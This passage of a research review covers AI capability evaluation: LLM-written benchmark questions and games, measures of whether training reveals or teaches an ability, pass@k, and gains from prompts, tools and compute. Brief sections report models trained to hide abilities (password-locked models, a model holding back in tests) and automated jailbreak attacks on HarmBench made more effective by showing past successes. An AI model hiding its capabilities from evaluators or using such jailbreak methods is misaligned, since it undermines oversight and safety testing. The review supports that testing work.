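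A designer is also limited to the settings it has. If a model can follow 15 actions of every type on the largest board, no combination of settings will bring its score down to 25%, and someone has to extend the generator. Claude Opus 4.1 suggested new settings for the airline task, such as how cooperative the customer is, and the researchers programmed the feasible ones. With these, the method at best came within 1.1 points of the target at the medium level and 1.7 at the hard level. At the two easier levels it did worse than with the human-designed settings, missing the target by up to 24.4 points.

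### Questions written from a model's mistakes

Many subjects, such as contract law, have no procedural generator. In *Adaptively evaluating models with task elicitation*, Brown, Balehannina and colleagues (2025) use a language model, which they call an evaluator agent, to write new questions aimed at the weaknesses of the model under test.

The tested model first answers an ordinary benchmark, and the program saves its answers and reasoning. The evaluator agent then reads a sample of the questions, marked right or wrong, and forms a hypothesis about the model's weaknesses. For GPT-4o mini on legal questions, one such weakness was long clauses with several exceptions and conditions. The agent writes a question to test the hypothesis. A separate judge model checks whether the question is correct, relevant and hard enough, and rejects between 40% and 70% of proposals. Another check rejects a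 further 20% to 50% because they are too similar to existing questions. The evaluator agent then uses the results to refine its hypothesis.

In experiments on legal questions, the agent wrote harder questions when it could see which answers were wrong, and even harder ones when it could read the model's reasoning. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, reading the reasoning made no difference.

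Their forecasting test avoids the need for an answer key. The tested model estimates the probability *a* of one event, the probability *b* of a second event if the first happens, and the probability *c* of both. By the rules of probability, *c* should equal *a* × *b*. Leaving out a small constant, the researchers measure the inconsistency as

v = |ab − c| / √( ab[a(1 − b) + b(1 − a)] + c(1 − c) )

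If a model answers 50%, 40% and 40%, then *ab* is 20% and v is about 0.34. We can calculate v before anyone knows how the events will turn out. The new questions produced about twice as much inconsistency as the original ones.

In a small human check of the method, 20 people examined 20 of the new TruthfulQA questions. The majority agreed with the judge model on every question, although individual checkers agreed with each other only 71% of the time. Finding no errors in 20 questions is still compatible with an error rate of up to about 14%. One example that Brown and colleagues print asks for the shape of a falling raindrop and labels two different options C, which may be a misprint. More seriously, two of the options are defensible. Large drops flatten into something like a hamburger bun, but small ones stay round, so "different shapes" is also a reasonable answer.

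Questions aimed at a strong model, such as GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, were generally hard for weaker models too. The exception was a set of forecasting questions aimed at o1-mini, which were disproportionately easy. Brown and colleagues suspect that o1-mini is a poor forecaster despite its good benchmark results. The shared difficulty across models is evidence that the agent finds more than the quirks of one model. It is much weaker evidence that the questions are sound, since a question with a wrong answer key is hard for every model. All these models are now old, and a stronger one may make fewer mistakes that an evaluator agent can recognise as a pattern.

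### Games written by a language model

In *Measuring General Intelligence with Generated Games*, Verma, Huang and colleagues (2025) also had a language model write the tasks, but without showing it anyone's answers. They asked OpenAI's o1 for the rules of 1,000 two-player games and a program to run each one. In one game, players take turns claiming the numbers from 1 to 25, and a player who claims a non-prime number also gives points to the opponent.

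The researchers removed games whose code crashed, ran too long or needed too much computing power. For each remaining game, they trained a program by having it play against itself, and saved four versions at different stages of training. They played the four versions against each other, six matches per pair, and chose the loser of the most one-sided pairing as the opponent for language models. If no version won more than 80% of its matches against another, they dropped the game. The remaining 126 games form the gg-bench benchmark.

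A language model's score is the share of games it wins. GPT-4o won 8.9%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 9.5%, DeepSeek-R1 32.5% and o1 36.3%, so o1 failed to win most of the games it had invented. Inventing rules is much easier than playing well, and the opponent's skill comes from its own training. A model can therefore write tasks above its own level if something else determines whether a player has succeeded.

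When the researchers repeated the process with GPT-4o as the writer, only 10 of 1,000 games survived, compared with 126 for o1, and eight of the ten were nearly identical to tic-tac-toe. Verma and colleagues take this as preliminary evidence that the benchmark can stay useful, because better models will write better games. The comparison shows that o1 produced varied, working games far more often than GPT-4o, but it is weaker evidence about difficulty and involves only two writers.

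A game of pure luck would usually pass the 80% rule, which was supposed to show that each opponent can be beaten. Four versions make six pairs. If the game has no draws, the chance that one side wins at least five of six matches is 22% for each pair, and the chance that this happens in at least one of the six pairs is about 77%. Games based on chance make up 11.7% of the benchmark, and some of the others may also involve luck. Playing more matches between the chosen pair would be an easy way to check whether the result was luck.

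### Wrong answers and narrow tasks

A good procedural generator computes the answer as it builds the problem, so its answer key is as reliable as its code. When a language model writes the questions, the key may be wrong, and searching for hard questions makes errors more likely.

Suppose an evaluator agent proposes 1,000 questions, 50 of which have wrong answer keys, and a judge model catches 40 of those 50 without rejecting any sound questions. A human check of the remaining 960 would find about 1% faulty. If a model answers 90% of the 950 sound questions correctly and disagrees with all ten wrong keys, it has 105 apparent failures, about one in ten of which come from wrong keys. A stronger model that answers 99% of the sound questions correctly and also disagrees with the wrong keys has about 20 apparent failures, and half of them come from wrong keys. If the evaluator keeps only the questions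 that the stronger model fails, half of the new benchmark is faulty, so the human check should concentrate on the failures.

The difficulty rating that worked best for Yuan and colleagues has the same weakness, because a model disagrees with the answer key more often when the key is wrong. Their measure of actual difficulty depends on the same keys, so some of the 0.415 correlation may reflect faulty questions. They also found that judge models can make the opposite mistake and treat hard questions as faulty. On mathematics problems they treated as entirely sound, the judge gave the harder ones lower marks for correctness, apparently because it wrote longer analyses of them and had more chances to go wrong. Using such a judge to filter questions would remove some of the best hard ones.

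Filters can also narrow the range of tasks. Filtering reduced the share of o1's games about combat from 31.1% to 9.4% and raised the share about numbers from 20.3% to 36.7%, probably because number games are easier to program correctly. Verma and colleagues intend their benchmark to measure general reasoning, but its content partly depends on which rules o1 could turn into working code.

Each generator makes only one type of puzzle by design. New puzzles prevent a model from memorising answers, but a developer can still train it on the same type. In the Agentick results, fine-tuning on 250,000 example moves from the same generators raised the share of expert puzzles that Qwen3.5-4B solved from 9.8% to 30.3%, even though the test puzzles were new. The fine-tuned model still did worse than GPT-5 mini on the tasks meant to test adaptation to new rules. A high score on generated puzzles may therefore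 reflect training on that type of puzzle more than a general ability to plan.

The model that writes the questions can affect a score much more than the model being tested. In the forecasting test, GPT-4o had an inconsistency score of 0.33 on questions written by Llama 3.1 70B and 0.62 on questions written by DeepSeek-R1. When Llama 3.1 70B was the tested model, the scores were 0.37 and 0.71. The two tested models ranked in the same order with either writer. Scores are comparable only if the same writer produced the questions under the same conditions.

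### Failures found by search

A search for failures finds them more often than ordinary use does. Suppose a model reviews contracts, and 1% of the clauses it sees contain nested exceptions. It misreads 60% of those clauses and 1% of all the others. Its ordinary failure rate is

0.01 × 60% + 0.99 × 1% = 1.59%

An evaluator agent finds the weakness and writes 40 questions about nested exceptions. The model fails about 24 of them, or 60%, which is 38 times its ordinary failure rate. If nested exceptions made up 10% of real clauses instead, the ordinary rate would be 6.9%, and if they made up 0.1%, it would be 1.06%. The results on the 40 questions would be the same in all three cases, so nobody could calculate the ordinary rate from them alone. The evaluator also needs to estimate how common such clauses are, for example by counting them in a random sample of real contracts. Rejecting questions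 that are too similar, as Brown and colleagues do, spreads the search over more weaknesses but doesn't measure how often each one comes up in real contracts.

Luck adds a separate bias. Suppose a model has no particular weakness and fails any question 2% of the time at random. An evaluator tries 1,000 questions and keeps the 20 that the model fails. By construction, the model scores 0% on this collection, but it would get about 98% right if it answered the same questions again. Evaluators should therefore repeat each question before they count a failure as a real weakness.

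For some purposes, such as assessing the risk of misuse, a search gives the more relevant result. People who want a model to produce something harmful also search for prompts that work, and they need only one, so the ordinary refusal rate would be a poor guide to what they could achieve. On 30 harmful requests from HarmBench, Brown and colleagues increased the success rate of their attacks by 40% over an earlier automated method by showing the evaluator agent similar attacks that had worked before.

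Searching for failures is a bad way to set an upper limit on a dangerous ability. If an evaluator agent looks for hacking tasks that a model can't do and the model fails 24 out of 40, the failures mainly show that the agent is good at finding such tasks. The 16 tasks the model completed are more important, because an attacker can choose which tasks to give it. To learn how dangerous the model is, the developer should have the agent look for the hardest harmful tasks the model can complete.

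## The difference between revealing a capability and teaching it

In the example of the 300 programming problems, an evaluator raised model B's score on the middle ones by 30 points by changing only the prompt. Suppose the evaluator had instead trained B on 200 solved problems, and its score had risen by the same 30 points. The training could have revealed an ability B already had or taught B something new.

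Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that scores may not distinguish revealing a capability from teaching it. Before training, a model with a latent ability can score the same as a model without it, and both can improve with more data. But if the ability is latent, someone with little data and computing power may be able to bring it out.

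### An ability that prompts do not reach

Cognitive scientists separate competence, which is having an ability, from performance, which is using it. A bilingual person who always speaks French at work may be just as competent in Arabic. Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, apply this distinction to small image generators. They trained the generators on pictures of large red, large blue and small red circles, then asked for small blue ones. Partway through training, the generators still drew the wrong thing when prompted normally, but they produced small blue circles when the researchers altered the network's internal signals. Since the weights were the same in both tests, the ability was present before a normal prompt could elicit it.

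The pictures were only 32 pixels wide, and it is still a hypothesis that large models behave the same way. To gauge whether a large language model already had an ability, researchers usually look at how little training it takes to produce it, or how far the improvement spreads.

### Few examples

A handful of examples can hardly teach a model a whole skill. *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* reports that training on 29 written-out solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, was enough to recover substantial reasoning performance in the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Instruct (parameters are the adjustable numbers in a network). The versions with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters improved only slightly or got worse.

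Because all three models had the same examples, the difference must come from the models. The largest may already have been able to reason, or it may learn faster from new material, and the number of examples can't show which. That number is more informative when researchers already know the model has the ability. In *Stress-testing capability elicitation with password-locked models*, for example, training on a few good answers restored most of the coding ability that one model had been trained to hide.

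The criterion fails on a short secret. A model trained on one line containing the eight-digit code to a safe can learn the code from that line, even though it did not know the code beforehand. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, ran a similar experiment. They trained a small Qwen2.5 model to read fields out of personnel records, and planted questions about secret random numbers whose answers appeared only in the training data.

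An eight-digit number in this experiment holds 26.4 bits of information, where one bit is the information in a fair coin toss. After three passes through the training set, the model had stored an average of 4.5 bits of a number that appeared once in the set, 18.9 bits of one that appeared four times, and 23.8 bits of one that appeared 16 times. The model therefore learned most of an entirely new number from 16 copies of one line, which is a tiny amount of data.

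### Few changed parameters

*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025), presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, measures elicitation by the number of parameters that training has to change. The researchers compared three versions of a model: the pretrained one, one with all its parameters fine-tuned, and one in which they trained only a few parameters chosen at random. They then calculated

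share of gap recovered = (score with few trained − pretrained score) / (score with all trained − pretrained score)

If the pretrained model scores 30% and the fully trained one 70%, a model that scores 50% has recovered half the gap. Training 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to half the gap, and recovering 95% took thousands to tens of thousands. A logistic curve described the relationship between the number of parameters trained and the share of the gap recovered across different task formats, subjects, model families and sizes, including reasoning models. These parameter counts are upper bounds, because a better choice of which parameters to train might recover as much with fewer.

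Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, used reinforcement learning instead of worked solutions. They started from LoRA, a common method that leaves each large table of weights W unchanged and adds the product of two thin tables, A and B:

W′ = W + AB

If W has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, it contains 16 million numbers, while the thinnest A and B contain 8,000 in total. The researchers' method, TinyLoRA, fixes almost everything about the added part in advance, using the main directions of W and some random tables. Training sets only a short list of numbers that determine how much of each random table to add, and all the layers can share one list.

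With 13 trained numbers, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached 91% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems. The 13 numbers take up 26 bytes, about as much as 26 letters of plain text, which is far too little to contain a course in arithmetic. How much the model improved is less clear, because the paper's text gives the untrained model's score as 76%, while its results table lists 88.2%, a figure from another study. The gain is 15 points by the first figure but only three or four by the second.

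The model had more room to improve on a set of six mathematics benchmarks, most of them harder. Its average score was 40.3% before training, 50.1% with 13 trained parameters, 53.2% with 196 and 55.2% with all 7.6 billion. Training 13 parameters thus gave about two-thirds of the gain from training all of them. Qwen models needed fewer parameters than Llama models on GSM8K, and Morris and colleagues suggest that Qwen may have seen similar problems in pretraining. If so, part of what the training revealed may be memory of those problems.

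A short secret also fits into very few parameters. Tan and colleagues found that LoRA tables can store between 2.0 and 3.4 bits per trained parameter on a small model. At 2 bits each, 13 parameters could hold about 26 bits, roughly one eight-digit number. This is a rough extrapolation, because they tested only tables with thousands of parameters or more, but it shows that a tiny change to a model can contain new information.

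A change to every parameter does not show that the model learned a lot. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) compares a model of 3 billion parameters with a mathematics training set of about 30 million bits. Fine-tuning on that set may adjust every parameter, but the data can supply only about a hundredth of a bit per parameter.

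### Excess description length

Donoway and colleagues measure the information directly, using an idea from data compression. A hypothetical sender transmits the labels of a training set (the correct answers) to a receiver who has an identical copy of the model. The lower the probability the model assigns to a label, the more bits it takes to send. After each label, the sender and receiver both train their copies on it, so the next label may take fewer bits.

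Excess description length (EDL) is the total cost of sending the labels in this way, minus what the same number of new labels would cost with the final model:

EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − n × L

Here ℓᵢ is −log₂ of the probability the model gives to label *i* just before training on it, n is the number of examples, and L is the final model's average −log₂ probability per label on new examples. The subtraction removes the uncertainty that remains after training, leaving the information the model took from the examples and can use on others.

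In two imaginary tasks, a model sorts contract clauses into four types. On both, its probability for the right type starts at 25%, a loss of 2 bits, and ends at 90%, a loss of 0.152 bits. In task A, the model already knows the types and only has to find out that the evaluator wants them. Its probability for the right type is 25% on the first example, 80% on the second, and 90% on the next three. In task B, the types are new to the model. The probability is 25% for the first 100 examples, 50% for the next 100, and 80% for the last 100, and further passes through the data raise it to 90%. A third set of examples has random labels, so there is nothing to learn.

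| | Examples | Bits while learning | Bits under the final model | EDL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task A | 5 | 2.78 | 0.76 | 2.02 |
| Task B | 300 | 332.2 | 45.6 | 286.6 |
| Random labels | 300 | 600 | 600 | 0 |

An evaluator who looked only at the scores before and after training would see the same improvement on A and B, but the model needed about 140 times as much information for B. The last row shows that memorising the training labels doesn't count, because it doesn't help with new ones.

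EDL should be small if training only has to select among abilities the model already has. Choosing one of 1,024 equally likely ways to read a task takes log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits. Donoway and colleagues also claim that a single yes-or-no label can provide many bits about which rule is right. This is possible for a lucky label but not on average. If only one of the 1,024 readings predicts "yes", a "yes" provides 10 bits, but the chance of getting one is 1 in 1,024, and the average gain is about 0.01 bits. Answers in language tasks are usually longer than one word, so one example can still contain a lot of information.

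### What separates eliciting from teaching in the data

According to Donoway and colleagues, the way EDL grows with the size of the training set also helps distinguish elicitation from teaching. In elicitation, the first examples produce most of the improvement, so EDL per example falls steadily as the set grows. In teaching, EDL per example may rise at first, because a model may have to learn several parts of a skill before it can handle new cases. If a task depends on 50 separate facts and each example contains one at random, it takes about 225 examples on average to see them all.

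They report seeing these patterns in models from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families and in TinyStories-1B, on arithmetic and reasoning tasks. In their most convincing experiment, they taught a model multiplication in one notation, then trained it on a related task. The earlier training reduced the information needed for the second task by a factor of 10 to 100, and the EDL pattern changed from that of teaching to that of elicitation. The researchers knew the model had the relevant skill because they had just taught it, whereas on most other tasks they are trying to find out whether the skill was latent.

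*Bits That Count* (2026), presented at ICML, also uses EDL and covers arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning. It reports that elicitation takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching a model to reach comparable performance. In many cases, a few bits from one example brought out a large fraction of the model's best achievable performance.

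Donoway and colleagues found a similar difference in how much information LoRA can absorb before it does clearly worse than training all the parameters. The limit was roughly 0.01 to 0.1 bits per trained parameter in elicitation and more than 1 bit in teaching. They have no theoretical explanation for these values. Limited storage probably doesn't explain the limit in elicitation, since Tan and colleagues found that such parameters can each hold 2 bits or more.

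EDL also depends on the training method, so a poorly chosen learning rate can change the result. Answer format is another source of error. A base model may answer "What is 2 + 2?" with "a simple addition problem", in which case the first training examples mainly teach it to reply with a number. Donoway and colleagues recommend counting only the bits in the answer itself. Their analysis covers training on given answers and doesn't yet extend to reinforcement learning.

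The secret code remains a hard case. If the final test is on other people's codes, EDL is close to zero because nothing carries over. If it is on the same code, EDL is at most about 26 bits, much closer to task A's EDL than to task B's. A small EDL may therefore mean either that the training selected an existing ability or only that the new material was short.

### Comparing the added information with the whole task

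Vergara-Browne and colleagues provide a way to handle the secret. They define the complexity of a task as the length of the shortest computer program that reaches a chosen score on it. The information that a model contains about the task is then

complexity without the model − complexity with the model

A program that prints the eight-digit code needs about 26 bits for the number and a little more for the instruction to print it. Access to a model that has never seen the code doesn't shorten the program, so the difference is zero and the model contributed nothing. A program that solves most school math word problems without a language model would presumably be enormous. With the pretrained model Olmo3-32B, a program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, reached 72.2% on GSM8K. Without such a program, the three pretrained models in the study scored between 2.6% and 29.6%.

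This calculation counts the program's own code and any examples or trained parameters stored in it, but not standard software libraries, so different methods can be compared on one scale. Prompts gave the best results among the shortest programs, training on a few compressed examples did best among mid-length programs, and stored LoRA parameters did best among the longest.

The amount of information a model needs also depends on the score the evaluator demands. SmolLM3, a pretrained model with 3 billion parameters, needed a program of about 6.2 gigabytes to reach its best GSM8K score of 58.4%. After post-training, its best score was 82.8%, and programs longer than about 10,000 bits hardly helped. Post-training made the ability much easier to reach. It may also have taught the model something, because the post-training data included the GSM8K training problems.

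In practice, researchers can only find an upper limit on the program length with the model, since a shorter program may always exist. They have no good way to estimate the length without the model. Vergara-Browne and colleagues also found no principled way to separate programs that reveal an ability from programs that teach one, and they report the whole curve of length against score instead.

### Transfer to tasks outside the training set

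Suppose an evaluator trains a model to find security flaws in Python programs, and the model also gets better at finding them in C programs. The training examples contained no C, so the model must have already had whatever knowledge of C it uses. The criterion also works for the secret code. Learning one person's secret code doesn't help a model with anyone else's, which suggests that the training taught it a fact.

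Morris and colleagues found some transfer. Training 13 parameters on one collection of difficult problems raised the model's score on a different set of competition problems from 30.0% to 54.5%. But both sets consist of mathematics problems with short answers. The model may have learned to work more carefully or to present its answers properly, which would help on either set.

Newly taught skills can transfer to other tasks, so transfer doesn't prove that the whole improvement was latent. A child who has just learned multiplication can soon calculate the area of a room. Similarly, in the multiplication experiment by Donoway and colleagues, teaching a model in one notation made a related task much easier. Conversely, a latent ability may appear only on tasks that resemble the training examples, so a lack of transfer doesn't prove that the ability was taught.

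### Success after many attempts

Repeated sampling raises the same question without any training. If a model solves a problem in a share *p* of its attempts, the chance that at least one of *k* independent attempts succeeds, known as pass@*k*, is

pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If the model's chance of success on each attempt is *p* = 2%, one attempt will almost certainly fail, but the chance of at least one success in 100 is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 87%. The model can produce a correct answer, but that is useful only if the user can recognise it. A program can check a formal proof, but someone who asks for medical advice 100 times has no easy way to pick out the two or so good answers.

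Models with the same average score of 2% can have very different pass@100 scores. A model that solves each problem in 2% of attempts has a pass@100 of 87%, while a model that always solves 2% of the problems and never solves the others has a pass@100 of 2%. Evaluators therefore have to calculate pass@*k* for each problem separately and then take the average.

Lucky guesses are a bigger difficulty. Tan and colleagues also planted secret two-digit codes. Before training, the model's average loss on the correct code was 9.1 bits, which corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 550. At that probability, the model would have about a 94% chance of producing the code at least once in 1,536 attempts, despite having no information about it. One success in many attempts is therefore not enough to show that a model has a capability. A better test uses problems whose answers are hard to guess and checks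 the reasoning as well as the final answer.

### Does reinforcement learning add reasoning ability?

Reinforcement learning makes rewarded answers more likely. In 2025, Yue and colleagues asked whether it gives language models reasoning capacity beyond the base model's. According to Tan and colleagues' summary, Yue and colleagues found that reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers mainly shifts probability among answers the base model can already produce. On this view, this training makes an existing ability more reliable.

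Researchers can test this view with pass@*k*. Suppose a base model solves problem X in 2% of attempts and problem Y in 0.5%. After reinforcement learning, it solves X in 80% of attempts but no longer solves Y, because training has concentrated on one style of solution.

| | Problem X | Problem Y | Average, 1 attempt | Average, 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2% | 0.5% | 1.25% | 99.7% |
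| After training | 80% | 0% | 40% | 50% |

The trained model does far better with one attempt per problem, but the base model solves more problems with 1,000 attempts. If real models showed this pattern on most problems, it would be hard to argue that the training had extended what they could solve.

The opposing argument is that "can already produce" means little without a limit on the number of attempts. A language model gives almost any text a nonzero probability, including proofs that nobody has found yet. Suppose a solution has 20 steps and the base model gets each one right half the time. It completes the whole solution about once in a million attempts. If training on shorter problems raises its success rate per step to 95%, it solves the long problem in 36% of attempts. For any realistic user the model has gained an ability, even if one can describe the change as reweighting. The newly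 solved problems can also provide rewards for the next round of training, which may bring harder problems within reach.

Tan and colleagues' experiments with planted secrets support the reweighting view in cases where the model rarely or never samples the right answer. They trained the same small model with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that draws several answers to each question and favours those with higher rewards. The model never produced an eight-digit secret, so it never got a reward for one. For a two-digit code that appeared 64 times in the data, at most ten of the 1,536 answers it drew were right, and the code's average surprisal fell only from 9.1 to 8.9 bits. When trained on the written answers instead, the model learned nearly all the information in the same codes.

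On three-digit addition, where the untrained model was already right 77% of the time, both methods reached about 94%. Reinforcement learning on this task stored about 57 bits specific to its 2,000 training examples, compared with 193 for training on written answers. So reinforcement learning can add information when the model often produces the right answer. These results come from one model with half a billion parameters on simple artificial tasks. Arbitrary numbers also differ from reasoning because nobody can work out a random code step by step, so there is no partial skill for the rewards to build on.

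Morris and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needs much smaller changes to a model than training on written solutions. With only 13 trained parameters, reinforcement learning reached 91% on GSM8K, compared with 83% for written solutions. They attribute this to the small amount of useful information in a reward, which provides at most one bit by marking an answer right or wrong. But three passes through their 7,500 GSM8K training problems, with four answers per problem, could provide up to 90,000 bits. That is small compared with pretraining but far more than 13 parameters can hold, so the one-bit limit alone can't show that reinforcement learning teaches nothing.

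The evidence fits the view that reinforcement learning reveals capabilities on some problems and teaches them on others. If the base model already finds a valid solution in a few hundred attempts, training mostly makes it more reliable. But if the base model fails in hundreds of thousands of attempts at a problem whose answer is hard to guess, and the trained model regularly solves it with sound reasoning, "more reliable" is a poor description of the change. Results for small *k*, the number of attempts per problem, can't distinguish these cases.

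### When the distinction matters

For someone who has a model's weights and wants to misuse it, only the total cost of reaching the ability matters. In *Tina*, Wang, Asilis and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning with LoRA to raise the reasoning performance of a 1.5-billion-parameter model by more than 20%. Their best model solved 43% of the problems on a mathematics competition, and training and evaluating it cost about $9. A developer considering publishing such a model's weights should assume that other people can afford the same training, whether it reveals the ability or teaches it.

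Vergara-Browne and colleagues suggest using their measure to decide whether to publish a model's weights. If access to the model hardly shortens the program for a dangerous task, publishing the weights doesn't make the task easier. But program length doesn't include the work of finding the program. The code to a safe takes 26 bits to write down, yet someone who doesn't have it may need millions of attempts to open the safe. How hard it is to get 29 good reasoning examples likewise depends on whether somebody has already built a model that can write them.

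Where an ability came from matters when the training data contain the dangerous knowledge. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on detailed laboratory protocols, and the model then passes a test on making a toxin. If the protocols included the steps the model had been missing, the result shows what people who already have those protocols could do with the model, but little about the risk from a novice who can only type questions into a chat window.

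The difference also matters if the concern is that a model is holding back. A model with a latent ability could use it after release without further training, but if the model learned the skill only during the test, the released version would lack it. *When does capability elicitation bound risk* describes two ways to look for the ability. Testers can prompt a version of the model that developers have trained to help with every request, or fine-tune the model on the dangerous task. Fine-tuning may teach the skill as well as reveal it, so a high score afterwards can overstate what the released model can do.

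For a developer who wants an upper limit, that error is on the safe side. If the model still fails after competent training that could have taught it the task, the developer doesn't need to distinguish revealing from teaching. The developer needs to find out where the ability came from only if the model scores high after training.

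## Elicitation by prompts, tools and computing budget

After fine-tuning a model, an evaluator may not know whether it already had an ability or learned it during fine-tuning. This is easier to tell when the weights stay the same and only the prompt, the tools or the computing budget changes. Any new success must then come from the existing weights, the evaluator's additions, or both, and the evaluator can inspect the additions.

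### Why the same weights can score higher

A long-established method is to put a few solved problems in the prompt before the one the model has to solve. These worked examples show which task the evaluator means and what an answer should look like, and large models can often pick up the pattern without any training. The clearest measured gains are old ones, collected in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023), a survey of other researchers' results. On SuperGLUE, a set of language tasks, a 6.7-billion-parameter version of OpenAI's GPT-3 given worked examples beat the 175-billion-parameter version without them. On two other benchmarks, the examples helped it beat a model only twice its size. *ELICIT* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2024) used such examples without lengthening the prompt, by recording the network's internal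 signals as it processed them and adding those signals back later.

Step-by-step reasoning helps because a language model does a roughly fixed amount of calculation for each token it writes. Writing out intermediate steps lets it do more calculation before it answers and build on earlier results. According to the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), a small model with time to reason can often outperform a much larger one that has to answer at once. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet can run with or without extended thinking on the same weights, so comparing the two modes isolates the effect of thinking. Rough estimates in Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* imply that thinking improved the model's scores about as much as tripling its training compute would have. Thinking also made its output 10 to 20 times longer.

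Asking for several answers raises the chance that at least one is right, but the evaluator then needs a way to pick it. The simplest is to take the most common answer. If the right answer comes up in 40% of attempts and no wrong answer in more than 15%, the most common answer among many attempts will nearly always be right. But if one wrong answer comes up in 45% of attempts, this method will usually pick it instead. Another way is to train a second model to check solutions. In a 2021 experiment that Davidson and colleagues analyse, a 6-billion-parameter model whose checker chose among 100 solutions did better on school mathematics problems than a 175-billion-parameter model that gave only one.

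Checking answers also uses computing power. *Scaling Evaluation-time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* (2025) approximates the computing power used for an answer as the model's size times the number of tokens it writes. By that measure, choosing among eight answers with a checker that reasons through each solution uses about as much computing power as choosing among 64 with a checker that gives its verdict directly.

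Tools can make up for what a model's weights lack. A calculator does exact arithmetic, a search engine finds facts that were not in the training data, and a programming environment lets a model run its own code and see the errors. In another result that Davidson and colleagues collected, GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on a programming benchmark by using LATS, a harness that let it test its programs, reflect on the failures and explore alternatives. GPT-4 had only a basic prompt with worked examples. LATS used about 80 times as much computing power per problem, and the gain came from both tools and repeated attempts. Tools don't always help. Researchers trained one small model to use five tools, including a translation system, but it did not get significantly better at translation.

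In a long task, the harness also determines what earlier information is available to the model. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a test of its GPT-5.6 Sol model on unfamiliar puzzle games. The official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, and deleted the oldest moves once the record of the game exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI changed two settings so that the harness kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it. The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as many tokens.

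A larger computing budget can allow longer reasoning, more attempts or more steps in a task. Many models have a reasoning-effort setting, which controls how much reasoning they generate before each reply. With the official ARC-AGI-3 harness, GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5% at low effort and 62.7% at maximum effort.

Most harnesses that work well use fairly mundane methods. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), stronger AI systems built harnesses for weaker models. Nearly all the harnesses for GPT-5.4-mini made sure the program could read the model's answer, and nearly all switched off random variation in its output. Many forced the model to reason step by step. Voting, checking and worked examples were much less common.

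Outside testers may also have less left to gain than these examples suggest, because developers do much of the elicitation themselves. METR (2024) found that OpenAI's post-training raised GPT-4's success rate on a collection of moderately easy agent tasks by 26 percentage points, about as much as moving from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4. METR's own improvements to the prompts, tools and computing budget added less. A commenter on the essay *We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad* guesses that the remaining gap has shrunk or stayed the same since GPT-4, because reinforcement learning now brings out much of what is easy to reach. The commenter excludes messy tasks whose results are hard to check.

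### Compute-equivalent gain

Ten points on one benchmark can mean far more than ten points on another. To compare enhancements, Davidson and colleagues convert each improvement into a compute-equivalent gain, which is the factor by which a developer would have had to increase training compute to get the same improvement. The calculation has four steps:

1. Measure the score of a model trained with an amount of compute C, without the enhancement.
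2. Measure the score of the same model with the enhancement.
3. Estimate the amount of compute C′ at which a model without the enhancement would reach the higher score.
4. Divide C′ by C.

The third step is the difficult one because nobody trains a new model just to measure the gain, but sometimes a larger model already exists. The two GPT-3 versions were trained on the same amount of text, so their training compute is proportional to their size, and the larger model used about 26 times as much (175 billion parameters against 6.7 billion). Since the smaller model scored higher, the gain from worked examples on SuperGLUE was at least 26.

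In other cases, Davidson and colleagues assume that every doubling of compute adds the same number of points. For example, a better way of training the checker of mathematics solutions added 8 points, while about 200 times more compute added 20. The gain is therefore

200^(8/20) ≈ 8

If the 200-fold increase had added only 10 points, the same 8-point improvement would have counted as a gain of 200^(8/10), or about 69. A large compute-equivalent gain can therefore mean that the enhancement is very good or that extra training barely helps on that benchmark. For one agent harness, the researchers estimated a gain of about 400 from only two data points on the effect of compute, and they call this estimate very uncertain.

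The often-quoted range of 5 to 20 comes from this survey, which actually reports that most of the enhancements had a gain above 5 and some had a gain above 20. Epoch AI's web page of the same title shortened this to "5 to 20x", and AISI repeats that range in its elicitation protocol. The individual estimates run from about 5 to more than 3,900, and most are for methods that involve some fine-tuning. Only three are for methods that need no training: worked examples (more than 26), step-by-step reasoning (more than 9) and an agent harness (more than 10).

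These three figures are also closer to best cases than to averages, because the researchers generally kept the highest gain on a benchmark. Researchers who propose new methods also tend to publish favorable comparisons. The estimate for step-by-step reasoning came from a model family whose largest model was undertrained for its size, and a better-trained one would have been harder to match. When Davidson and colleagues repeated the calculation with other models and mostly less mathematical tasks, they got gains of only 1.2 to 2 on seven benchmarks. On the eighth, the calculation gave a meaningless result because the larger model did worse than the smaller one.

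Epoch AI later applied the method to reasoning models. It fitted a curve relating compute to scores for OpenAI's GPT models, then found the point on the curve that matched the score of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. On a set of doctoral-level science questions, o1's advantage over GPT-4o was equivalent to about nine times more compute. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the central estimate was about ten times, with a range from 1 to 100. Reinforcement learning and longer thinking contributed roughly equally, and because their effects multiply, each was equivalent to about three times more compute. Only the longer thinking left the model's weights unchanged. About 10% of the benchmarks showed essentially no improvement. Epoch AI had to guess which older models the reasoning models were based on, and it calls the estimates highly uncertain.

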